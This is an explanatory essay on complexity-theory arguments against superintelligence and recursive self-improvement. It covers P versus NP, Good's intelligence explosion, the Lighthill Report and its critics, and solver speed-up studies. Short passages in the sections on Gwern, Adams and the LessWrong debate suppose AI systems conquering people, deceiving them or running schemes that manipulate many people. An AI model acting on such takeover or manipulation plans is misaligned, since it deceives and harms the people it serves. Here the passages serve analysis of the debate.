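# Complexity-theoretic objections to superintelligence and the intelligence explosion, and the replies

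## What is the complexity argument against superintelligence?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the amount of computation needed to solve a problem, usually counted in steps, grows as the problem gets larger. For some problems, such as putting a list in alphabetical order, it grows slowly enough that even very long lists are practical to sort. For many others, including routing, packing and scheduling problems that businesses face, every known general method is impractically slow on some inputs of moderate size.

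Several writers argue from complexity theory that a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could achieve only a little more than people can, because it would face the same hard problems. Some of them add that an AI could not improve itself at an accelerating pace, because designing a better mind is a hard problem too. Critics reply that the theory concerns worst cases, exact answers and problems of unlimited size, and that it implies little about practical ability.

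### How theorists measure difficulty

The textbook example is the travelling salesman problem: given n cities and the distances between them, find the shortest round trip that visits each city once. The number n is the size of the problem. The crudest method is to calculate the length of every possible round trip. There are (n − 1)!/2 such trips, or 181,440 for ten cities and about 60 million billion for twenty.

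Cleverer exact methods exist, but nobody has found one whose number of steps grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster because each added item doubles the number of steps. At n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, which a computer running a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

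Theorists sort problems into classes along this line. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes a convention of treating P as the class of problems that people can feasibly solve in practice. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. The salesman's problem is in NP when phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as "is there a round trip shorter than 5,000 kilometres?", because checking a suggested route takes only n additions. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

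Hard problems are connected by reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another. Suppose that only some pairs of towns have a direct road between them, and we want a round trip that visits each of n towns once using only direct roads. Give each pair with a road the distance 1 and each pair without one the distance 2, then run a travelling-salesman solver on these distances. A round trip of total length n exists exactly when a road-only trip exists, so a fast travelling-salesman solver would also solve the road problem fast. A problem is NP-hard when every problem in NP can be translated into it in this way, and NP-complete when it is also in NP. A fast general method for any NP-hard problem would therefore give fast methods for every problem in NP.

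No one has proved that a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems is impossible. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the odds that P differs from NP at 96 per cent. He had earlier lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 per cent, after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the hardest cases of a central NP-complete problem require fully exponential time. Calling a problem NP-hard therefore means that no polynomial-time method for it is known and that most experts expect none. People in this debate often mistakenly treat the term as a synonym for "exponential".

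### What a hardness result leaves open

Asymptotic complexity describes growth as n increases without limit. It ignores constant factors, the multipliers on running time that do not depend on n, so it does not distinguish between two machines running the same method even if one is a million times faster. An improvement can also matter in theory without being of immediate practical use. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that improves on the long-standing n log n running time by raising the logarithm to the power 0.9999999999999. The result was a theoretical sensation, but Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), did not expect anyone to use it in practice soon.

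NP-hardness also describes the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if its hard inputs are rare. Travelling-salesman problems on real maps are usually easier than the worst case, and the essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, cites instances of up to 85,900 cities for which people have found the exact optimum. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a 1992 theorem of Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with just two hidden units and one output can fit a given set of examples. Engineers still train networks with billions of connections. They do not need a perfect fit on every conceivable data set, and the paper warns against treating the theorem as a conclusion about the cases that arise in practice. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical inputs, since a code that is hard to break only in rare cases is worthless. They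 rely on problems that seem to meet this requirement, such as factoring large numbers, which nobody has shown to be NP-hard.

Practitioners also often accept approximate solutions. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Approximation is less helpful for some other problems. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on one standard approximation technique is NP-hard for a whole range of optimisation problems, as Aaronson explained on *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026).

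Finally, complexity theory measures how many steps it takes to find an answer, but not how valuable the answer is. The value of cutting the last one per cent from a delivery route depends on the haulage business, and a firm with thin margins may care about it a great deal.

### Search trees and Good's argument

In planning and game-playing problems, the possibilities branch like a tree. A player considers each available move, then each reply to it, then each answer to that. If every position offers b choices (the branching factor) and the player looks d moves ahead (the depth), the last level of the tree holds bᵈ positions. This rapid growth is called a combinatorial explosion. A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million positions four moves ahead and more than 2 trillion eight moves ahead.

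By the same formula, a machine that examines N positions reaches a depth of log N / log b, so a chess program that searches exhaustively gains slightly less than two moves of depth when it becomes a thousand times faster. In its simplest form, the intuition behind the objection is that an enormous increase in resources produces only a small improvement. That is correct for exhaustive search, but strong chess programs discard most branches early using heuristics, which are methods that work well on many inputs without a guarantee that they work on all.

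The objection opposes a view that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", with human intelligence left far behind. The mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train more capable successors, repeatedly over generations.

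Good's premises are too weak to establish his conclusion. They imply that a machine better than us at design could produce a better machine than we could, but not that the next improvement would arrive sooner than the last one or be as large. If the difficulty of design grows faster than the designers' ability, progress becomes very slow. Most complexity objections to the intelligence explosion focus on this gap between the premises and the conclusion.

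### The objection in eight steps

Critics of superintelligence have seldom written out the complexity argument in full. Gwern, who rejects the argument, reconstructed it by starting from posts by the technologist Ramez Naam and filling in the missing premises. The table restates each step of the reconstruction alongside the type of reply made against it.

| Step | Claim | Where the replies strike |
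|--|--|--|
| 1 | Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve belong to hard complexity classes. | Agents rarely need general, exact, worst-case solutions. |
| 2 | Problems in those classes are solvable only at small sizes. | People routinely solve very large instances. |
| 3 | The best agent therefore handles problems only slightly larger than other agents do. | Constant factors and extra hardware can make the gap wide. |
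| 4 | Handling slightly larger problems earns only slightly more reward. | In competition, narrow margins can decide everything. |
| 5 | Slightly more reward makes little difference in the long run. | Small advantages compound. |
| 6 | So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-run effects. | Follows from steps 1 to 5. |
| 7 | If each AI has small effects, all AIs together have small effects. | Software can be copied in vast numbers. |
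| 8 | So the arrival of intelligent AI changes little. | Follows from steps 6 and 7. |

Step 2 is false if read literally, because NP includes all the easy problems in P. If we charitably read "NP" as "NP-hard", step 2 has the same problem as step 1. Gwern lists seven ways around a hard problem, including randomised methods that are occasionally wrong, methods specialised to one kind of input, and changing the task. For example, a warehouse robot that sees badly can follow lines painted on the floor. Board games are the most awkward case for the objectors. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that the hardness of some mathematical problems would keep people in work, and cited chess and Go as the impressive feats of machines. Yet generalised Go may well be harder than any problem in NP, as Gwern points out, and programs surpassed human players long ago.

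The reply to step 3 is weaker than Gwern suggests. Gwern argues that careful code and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude, which might double the manageable problem size or multiply it by ten. That is right for a method whose running time grows as n², since a hundredfold speed-up allows problems ten times larger. But if the running time grows as 2ⁿ, a thousandfold speed-up adds only about ten to n. The reply therefore depends on better heuristics or on the replies to the later steps.

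Those later replies hardly concern computation. They point out that small advantages can bring large rewards. A horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second takes the whole prize, and an investor who keeps an edge of one per cent a year ends up very rich. Step 7 fails for a different reason. If engineers could run emulations of human brains on computers, millions of copies, each available wherever there is hardware, would transform an economy even if they were no better than people at hard problems.

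Gwern argues that any one of these objections, if true, is enough to refute the argument. This is logically fair, since a valid argument with a false premise doesn't prove its conclusion. But refuting an argument that AI will have small effects doesn't show that it will have large ones. Gwern also constructed the version of the argument being refuted. A critic who cares only about self-improvement can drop step 1 and concede the point about emulations without weakening their main objection.

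### Three claims that people run together

That critic's claim differs from the claim that no mind can get far beyond ours, and both differ from the economist's complaint that progress is getting expensive. People use the word "complexity" for all three, and often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

Almost no one disputes that hard problems limit what any mind can do, if this means only that no mind can be omnipotent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) grants that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) cautions that progress far beyond human level would not guarantee a cure for ageing or the power to rearrange matter at will. The dispute is over how high the limit is, and a proof that one exists doesn't settle that. Nor does a limit rule out an intelligence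 explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes several points where an explosion might stop: at the limits of intelligence itself, of silicon chips, or of neural networks as a kind of algorithm, or earlier, because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Any of these could lie well above the human level.

One claim is that each further gain in ability takes exponentially more resources. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends a related claim, that extra reasoning ability meets diminishing returns in open-ended, realistic settings and that intelligence does not simply scale with computing power. This is an empirical question that no theorem about NP-hard problems settles, because the answer depends on which tasks one counts and on which scale one measures ability. Even if the claim is true, ability need not stagnate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that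 "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If ability rises by one unit for every tenfold increase, it rises by one unit a year for as long as the trend lasts. They describe this as slow progress, in contrast to the exponential growth that would follow if ability rose in proportion to effective compute.

The claim about self-improvement is narrower: building a better AI is itself so hard that the feedback loop stalls. Naam made a well-known calculation to this effect, but rising difficulty alone is not enough to establish the claim. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that researchers can find each idea only once and have already used up some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data, so every further improvement takes more effort than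 the last. An explosion can still occur in the paper's model if a one per cent rise in the level of AI technology raises the absolute pace of progress by more than one per cent, and keeps doing so as the technology advances. This depends on whether the research effort contributed by improved AI systems grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, which cannot be determined from worst-case complexity theory.

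### Adams, Max H and the ground between

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, gives hardness a larger role than any other recent writer does. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that worries about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" or compute bounds on it. There are settled theorems about hardness, and Adams thinks two of their features are decisive. They hold for any physical machine that works on principles we now understand. They also concern problems themselves, so they cover every possible method of solution, including those only a superhuman mind would think of. Adams infers that natural hard problems already constrain any AI as they constrain people, and suggests that engineers could deliberately add further constraints. Adams concludes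 that anyone who proposes drastic restrictions on AI research should first produce a formal theory at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

The complaint about vagueness has some force, because "superintelligence" is an informal notion and many arguments about it assume unlimited computing power. But the generality that Adams admires comes from abstracting away from the machine, so the theory cannot rank machines. Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, observes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains just as it limits computers, and that robots trying to conquer us would need only imperfect heuristics that are better than our own imperfect ones. Adams also never shows that the dangerous tasks, such as deceiving people, require solving an NP-hard problem in full generality. Near the end, Adams concedes not offering an exact correspondence between cryptography and AI safety, and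 describes the aim as raising the standard of discussion.

A LessWrong contributor who writes as Max H takes the opposite position in the first of *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023), arguing that complexity theory is of no practical use in determining the bounds on AI or human capabilities. Max H accepts that if P differs from NP, even a superintelligence cannot run a deterministic method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. But it may still solve any particular instance by using a heuristic or a regularity in the data, or find a plan that avoids the problem altogether. In the discussion under the post, Max H describes a common mistake in such arguments. Someone asserts that building nanotechnology is intractable, when the provably NP-hard problem is the general form of some abstract modelling problem that they assume the builder would have to solve.

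One critic in the same thread was unpersuaded, writing that decision-makers meet NP-hard problems all the time, such as allocating resources optimally, and can only get around them by accepting a worse solution. The critic added that approximations introduce uncertainty, which accumulates over a long plan, so a scheme that depends on manipulating many people can fail because one of them becomes suspicious. This is a reasonable worry about long plans in a world full of other agents, but it has rather little to do with NP-hardness. The critic more or less admits this by using "intractable" to mean that guessing takes more effort than running the experiment. Another reader asked whether intelligence must ultimately rely on trial and error among a rapidly growing number of possibilities. The reply was that engineers design engines and processors without trying every arrangement of parts, though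 someone who did not know this in advance might have guessed that it was impossible.

Still, a problem's complexity class gives some practical evidence about whether an AI could solve it. A LessWrong post that recommended Gwern's essay and shared its title, *Complexity no bar to AI*, originally treated such evidence as approximately zero. A commenter objected that learning a task's complexity class does shift reasonable expectations. Sorting takes about n log n steps and is easy, while theorists believe that simulating quantum mechanics lies outside P, and chemists do find it hard. The post's author withdrew the strong version of the claim. The commenter considered complexity a decent heuristic, and a better one when applied to the average case of an approximation instead of the worst case of an exact answer.

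## Where did the argument come from, and how did its early predictions fare?

People have used combinatorial explosion to forecast the limits of AI for more than fifty years, so we can now check some of their forecasts. The most influential early one came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work in fluid dynamics. Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications from AI researchers and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and questioning people in the field, and finished his survey in July 1972. The Council published it with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

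### What Lighthill argued

In his survey, Lighthill approved, with reservations, of automating particular tasks, such as reading print or assembling products, and of modelling the nervous system on computers. He criticised the general research in between, on machines that could see, plan, play games or converse. He called this work "building robots" and judged that it had largely failed.

Results had disappointed researchers across the field, and Lighthill singled out one general cause, their failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. A program with a large store of knowledge has to consider ways of combining the items in it, and the number of combinations grows explosively with the size of the store. In theorem proving, for example, logicians had described mechanical procedures that will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, and in the 1950s people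 hoped that computers could run them. Lighthill reported that the explosion rapidly cancelled out any gain from faster machines. Programs that learned to recognise words from many different speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Even Terry Winograd's much-admired program at MIT, which discussed blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English, needed a large computer and conversed slowly. Lighthill expected the explosion to obstruct any attempt to extend the program to a much wider range of subjects.

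Lighthill knew that heuristics could cut a search down, and reported that nothing else had worked in general problem solving. But he saw heuristics as human experience stored in a program, so he credited a heuristic program's success mainly to people. His main example was chess. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced English county club players, and masters beat them easily. The programs looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that weighs many features of a position. People had devised the formula, and the computer contributed speed and reliability.

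Lighthill used chess in his survey to help readers choose between two views of the future, but he gave no date for master-level play. Some respected scientists had written to say that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. Most researchers who studied general problem-solving programs had concluded that no highly general system would learn effectively over a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century. Lighthill agreed with them, and predicted that over the next 25 years AI would split into separate specialities, each tied to its own application. He considered anything after 2000 too uncertain to discuss.

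### What followed for funding

*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* describes a decade-long loss of confidence among British academics, with a milder version in the United States. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Bundy, who had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, recalls a drastic cut across the world.

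It is hard to say how much of this was due to the argument about combinatorial explosion. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Council had given preliminary guidance for the supposedly independent survey. Agar also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. The Council was also worried because Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers and the senior people at Edinburgh were quarrelling. Combinatorial explosion gave the Council a mathematical reason for a decision it may have been inclined to make anyway.

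Confidence in AI returned, although the mathematics had not changed. Howe credits the recovery to practical successes, especially expert systems, which are programs that apply extensive specialist knowledge to a narrow task. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey Programme in information technology, and the academic staff of Edinburgh's AI department soon grew from 4 to 15.

### The replies at the time

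Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, called the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against general AI research. He replied that researchers had known about the problem for years, and that AI would be a dull subject if blind search were enough to produce intelligence. He argued that nobody could yet know whether good heuristics would cope with very large bodies of knowledge, so Lighthill's pessimism was almost an act of faith. But he conceded that no one could see how a program might create its own heuristics.

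Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, gave the fullest account of how knowledge reduces search. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he called the combinatorial explosion the AI researcher's "natural enemy" and described combating it as almost the whole of the craft. One example came from programs that interpret line drawings of solid objects. Each line may be a convex edge, a concave edge, the border of a shadow and so on, and one kind of junction between lines has about 6 million conceivable labellings. Only about ten can occur in a picture of real flat-sided objects, so a program that knows some geometry can ignore the rest.

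The savings were as large in chemistry. DENDRAL, a program that works out a molecule's structure from measurements of its fragments, faced 11,428,365 possible structures for one ether. Its stored theory of chemical stability and the fragment data reduced them to 22,366, and one further type of measurement left a single candidate. Michie's third case was the puzzle of covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two opposite corner squares have been removed. Trial and error is hopeless on a large board, but the two missing squares have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible on a board of any even size. People had found this argument, and Michie admitted that nobody had written a program that could invent the similar trick used for the game of Nim.

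John McCarthy, who founded the AI laboratory at Stanford, objected in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill discussed the combinatorial explosion as though it were a recent disappointment. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning and usually used the word "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

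McCarthy also thought that Lighthill had misunderstood chess programs by assuming, as the first people to write them had, that the skill lay in the evaluation function. Experiments showed that the choice of which lines to examine mattered more, since a program that blundered had usually failed to look at the right line. McCarthy had prepared the same point for a debate at the Royal Institution in June 1973, which the BBC filmed. The University of Edinburgh's AIAI, in *BBC TV* (2017), lists the speakers as Lighthill, Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. In his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy put tree search first among the mechanisms that AI should study. He also defended toy problems there, arguing that chess is to AI what the fruit fly is to genetics, and that nobody would advise geneticists to work on elephants.

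McCarthy was right that researchers had known about the obstacle for twenty years, but that did not mean they had overcome it. Both sides agreed that knowledge makes search manageable in narrow fields, and Lighthill praised DENDRAL for this. They disagreed about whether anyone could supply enough knowledge for a broad field, which depended on whether machines could acquire it for themselves. Michie pointed to an encouraging case in Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had already learned to play at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel did.

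### From explosion to NP-completeness

Lighthill pointed out that a program that tries every combination takes too long, which left open whether a faster method exists. Theorists were just then discovering how much depended on the answer. In 1971 Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto published a paper on theorem proving, one of the areas that Lighthill was about to criticise. Cook showed how to translate any problem in NP into the question of whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The variables describe the state, at every step, of a computer that is checking a proposed solution, and the formula can be made true exactly when some solution passes the check. A fast method for answering this question would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Leonid Levin reached a similar result independently in the Soviet Union and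 published it in 1973.

In 1972 Richard Karp, at Berkeley, showed that 21 familiar problems are NP-complete, including versions of packing, scheduling and finding a round trip through a network. A fast general method for any one of them would give fast methods for all the others, so researchers in separate fields had in effect been working on the same problem. This gave the informal worry a formal counterpart, because a critic could now point out that no one in any of these fields had found such a method.

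The new theory didn't settle the dispute between Lighthill and his critics, though. If no fast general method exists, then programs that rely on general logic will fail on large problems, as Lighthill said, and researchers must use heuristics, as McCarthy said they always had. The theory also doesn't apply to Lighthill's main example, chess, because asymptotic complexity concerns problems that grow without limit, and the ordinary chessboard is fixed at 64 squares.

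### Later versions

The argument revived in the 2010s, now aimed at the "singularity", the point at which an intelligence explosion would supposedly carry technology beyond human understanding or control. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that it would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to write the software we must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought detailed understanding would come too slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, they explain that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories.

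"Complexity" here means the intricacy of the brain, not the number of steps in a computation. Allen and Greaves added the claim that each research discovery makes the next one harder. Their date is still almost twenty years away, but their route to it looks doubtful, because engineers built the AI systems of the 2020s without a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves contrasted the brain, in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job, with a computer's billions of identical transistors. An artificial neural network starts as nearly identical units, and training then produces the intricate detail without anyone having to understand it first.

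In 2014 Ramez Naam revived the argument from computational complexity and applied it to self-improvement. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes posts in which Naam observes that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard. Naam suggests that designing minds may be hard in the same way, and calculates that an AI's successive improvements would then shrink. One of Naam's examples was protein folding, some important cases of which are exponentially difficult. In 2020 the program AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, having learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics. Naam's statement about exact quantum modelling on ordinary computers still holds, but the difficulty of exact modelling was a poor guide to when biologists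 would get usable structures.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, listed complexity as one of several separate objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Believers in a singularity often appeal to the exponential growth of computing power. Walsh replied that even exponential growth cannot keep up with problems whose required computation grows faster, and that no increase in speed will solve a problem that no method can solve. He denied that machdines' intelligence would increase at a runaway pace, but not that it would surpass people's. His version of the argument is more careful than earlier ones, but it still needs a reason to think that improving an AI is one of these problems.

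Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, applied the argument to jobs. He expected hard mathematics to keep people in work "at least for now". This inference was weak even at the time, because proofs that a problem is hard or impossible for computers also apply to human mathematicians. AI systems have since settled prominent open questions in mathematics. Myhrvold also thought that running over rough ground and reading body language would be nearly impossible for machines in the foreseeable future.

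### The record

| Judgement or forecast | What happened |
|--|--|
| Lighthill: recognising handwriting appears completely out of reach | Machines were reading handwritten cheques and postal addresses by the late 1990s |
| Lighthill: learning to recognise speech looks feasible only for tiny vocabularies | Dictation programs that knew tens of thousands of words went on sale in the 1990s |
| Lighthill: prospects are poor for translation programs versatile enough to sell | Online translators had hundreds of millions of users by the 2010s |
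| Lighthill: no highly general learning system in the twentieth century | Correct |
| Lighthill's correspondents: machines more intelligent than people by 2000 | Wrong |
| Allen and Greaves: no singularity by 2045 | Not yet due |
| Myhrvold: running over rough ground is all but impossible for machines | Four-legged robots now do it |

In chess both sides were partly wrong. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would play above amateur level by 1978, and lost when the Scottish international master David Levy beat the leading program that year. He also expected that master-level play would probably require programs that could handle general patterns of position, but programs reached master strength in the early 1980s mainly by searching faster. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, just within Lighthill's 25-year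 forecast period. Lighthill's remark about who deserved the credit still partly applied, because people had designed Deep Blue's evaluation function with a grandmaster's help.

Go was a better test, since a typical position offers around 250 legal moves and fast search alone had produced only weak programs. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions, and had trained them on human games and then on games against itself. A year later AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone and defeated the best existing programs. Programs could now create their own heuristics, which solved Sutherland's problem, at least for board games.

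The mathematics behind the failed forecasts still holds, but the forecasts went wrong in applying it to particular tasks. AlphaGo examined only a minute fraction of the enormous number of paths through a game of Go. Lighthill was right that the number of possibilities in an unguided search grows explosively, but he concluded that machines would do well only where people had supplied detailed knowledge. That was true of the programs of 1972, and it stopped being true once computers were fast enough, and data plentiful enough, for programs to learn such knowledge themselves.

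Still, the observation held for decades. General-purpose logic programs disappointed, the expert systems of the 1980s succeeded in narrow fields, and general systems that learn from a large body of knowledge arrived only around 2020. In a 1986 interview that Agar cites, Lighthill claimed that AI had developed very much as forecast. Over the period the survey covered, his claim was closer to the truth than the predictions of the optimists who had written to him.

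The record is also weaker evidence about superintelligence than it may seem. People can understand speech, read handwriting and translate, so the human brain was already proof that the combinatorial explosion doesn't put these tasks out of reach of a physical device. A forecast that machines would never manage them was likely to fail. There is no such proof for abilities that nobody has. Machines have far surpassed the best people at chess and Go, but these games have fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn who won as soon as each game ends.

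## How far do faster machines get on exponentially hard problems?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching faster than earlier programs, whereas Go programs needed a better method before extra speed helped much. Objectors correctly point out that for any one method that takes exponentially many steps, even an enormous gain in speed barely increases the size of the problems it can solve. But programmers can also change the method, and in some well-studied fields this has helped at least as much as faster hardware.

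### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Suppose a method takes f(n) steps on a problem of size n, and the computer running it becomes s times faster. In the same time as before, it can now solve a problem of size m, where f(m) = s × f(n). If f(n) = nᵏ, then m is n multiplied by the k-th root of s. If f(n) = bⁿ, then m = n + log s / log b, so the speed-up adds the same amount to n whatever n is.

The table starts with a budget of 10¹² steps, which takes about a quarter of an hour on a computer that runs a billion steps a second. It then shows the effect of making the computer a million times faster.

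| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Effect of the speed-up |
|--|--|--|--|
| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | multiplies n by 100 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 289 | 434 | adds about 145 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 59 | adds about 20 |
| 35ⁿ (exhaustive chess search, n moves ahead) | 7 | 11 | adds about 4 |

The gains of 145 and 20 are both increases of about 50 per cent. When the number of steps needed grows exponentially with problem size, the largest solvable size is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps available. Going from 10¹² to 10¹⁸ steps raises that logarithm by half, whatever the base. Another millionfold speed-up would raise it by only a third.

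Lowering the base, which depends on the method and not the hardware, helps far more than using a faster computer. Replacing a method that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes 1.1ⁿ makes the largest solvable problem about seven times bigger for any given number of steps. Raising the limit from n = 39 to n = 289 with the old method would require a computer about 10⁷⁵ times faster, which no conceivable hardware could achieve.

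### Searching a game tree with a lower base

In the 1950s, chess programmers found a way to lower the base of the exponential. Suppose a player knows that move A keeps the game level, and then finds that one reply to move B wins the player's queen for nothing. The player can reject B without looking at the opponent's other replies, because the opponent can already make B worse than A. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree, and it gives the same evaluation as an exhaustive search to the same depth.

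In the best case, the program must examine all of one side's moves but only one reply to most of them, so the number of positions grows by a factor of 35, then 1, then 35 again. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives the exact count, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had proved. With b moves in every position and an even depth d, the program examines 2b^(d/2) − 1 positions at the last level instead of bᵈ. For a chess search eight moves deep, that is about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion. The effective branching factor falls from 35 to its square root, about 6, so the program can look twice as far ahead in the same time.

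To achieve this saving, a program must examine the best move first in every position. If it always examined the best move last, it would save nothing. Programs therefore guess which moves are best, for example by trying captures early, along with moves that refuted the opponent's play in similar positions. A wrong guess slows the search but does not change the answer, so a program can safely use even rough knowledge of chess to reduce the search.

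Later programs went further by giving up this guarantee. They search the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, which brings the effective branching factor below 2, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. In *Branching Factor of top engines*, a post on a computer-chess forum, Laskos measured 2.51 for a program from 2002 and 1.61 for the much newer Stockfish 3. Better software has therefore made faster hardware more useful. A thousandfold speed-up adds only about two moves of depth to an exhaustive search, but it adds seven or eight at a branching factor of 2.51 and more than fourteen at 1.61.

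These extra moves are worth less than they appear, because the program examines many lines only shallowly and can miss a surprise. The trade still produced stronger play. Regan describes an experiment in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster.

### Hardware against software in exact solvers

Some software has improved in a similar way while still proving that its answers are the best possible. An important example is software that solves mixed-integer programs. These are problems in which a planner chooses quantities to minimise a cost under a set of constraints, and some of the quantities, such as the number of aircraft assigned to a route, must be whole numbers. The general problem is NP-hard. Without the whole-number requirement, it becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve.

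A typical solver first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement. If the answer is 2.5 aircraft, it splits the problem into one branch with at most two aircraft and another with at least three, and repeats the process in each. It discards a branch when the cheapest plan there, even with fractions allowed, costs more than a whole-number plan it has already found. Researchers have reduced the number of branches by adding constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones, and by exploiting symmetries.

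*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best commercial programs from about 2001 with those of 2020. On average, hardware had become about 20 times faster, and better algorithms made the programs about 50 times faster again on the mixed-integer problems that both old and new programs could solve within a day, for a total speedup of about 1,000 times. On one problem, the number of branches fell from 687,056 to 915.

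These averages leave out the problems that the old programs could not solve. Of 240 problems in a modern benchmark, 149 remained unsolved after every old program had run for a full day, even on a modern computer. The new programs typically solved them in a couple of minutes. Extra time helped the old programs very little, since across the whole study only 14 problems took them between two hours and a day. Koch and colleagues conclude that when a previously unsolvable problem is solved, the cause is almost always a better algorithm.

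The factor of 50 is much less reliable than it looks. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that software alone made mixed-integer solvers 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. The two figures differ in the periods they cover, the test problems and the way the speedup is calculated. Koch and colleagues could get speedup factors anywhere from 37 to 8,125 from one benchmark by changing the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems. They also warn that developers had tuned the newer programs on these benchmarks.

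In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated hardware from software more directly, using a different problem. Their experiment tested programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true, the problem that Cook had shown to be NP-complete. They ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number solved.

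| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|--|--|--|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Twenty years of software progress helped slightly more than twenty years of hardware progress, and the two together helped far more than either alone. The oldest solver, Grasp, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. On average, the old solvers solved 27 more formulas on the new computer than on the old one, while the new solvers solved 97 more. We would expect this difference if the new solvers' running times grow more slowly with problem size, although Fichte and colleagues suspect that some of the new solvers also did badly on the old computer because their designers had tuned them for modern hardware.

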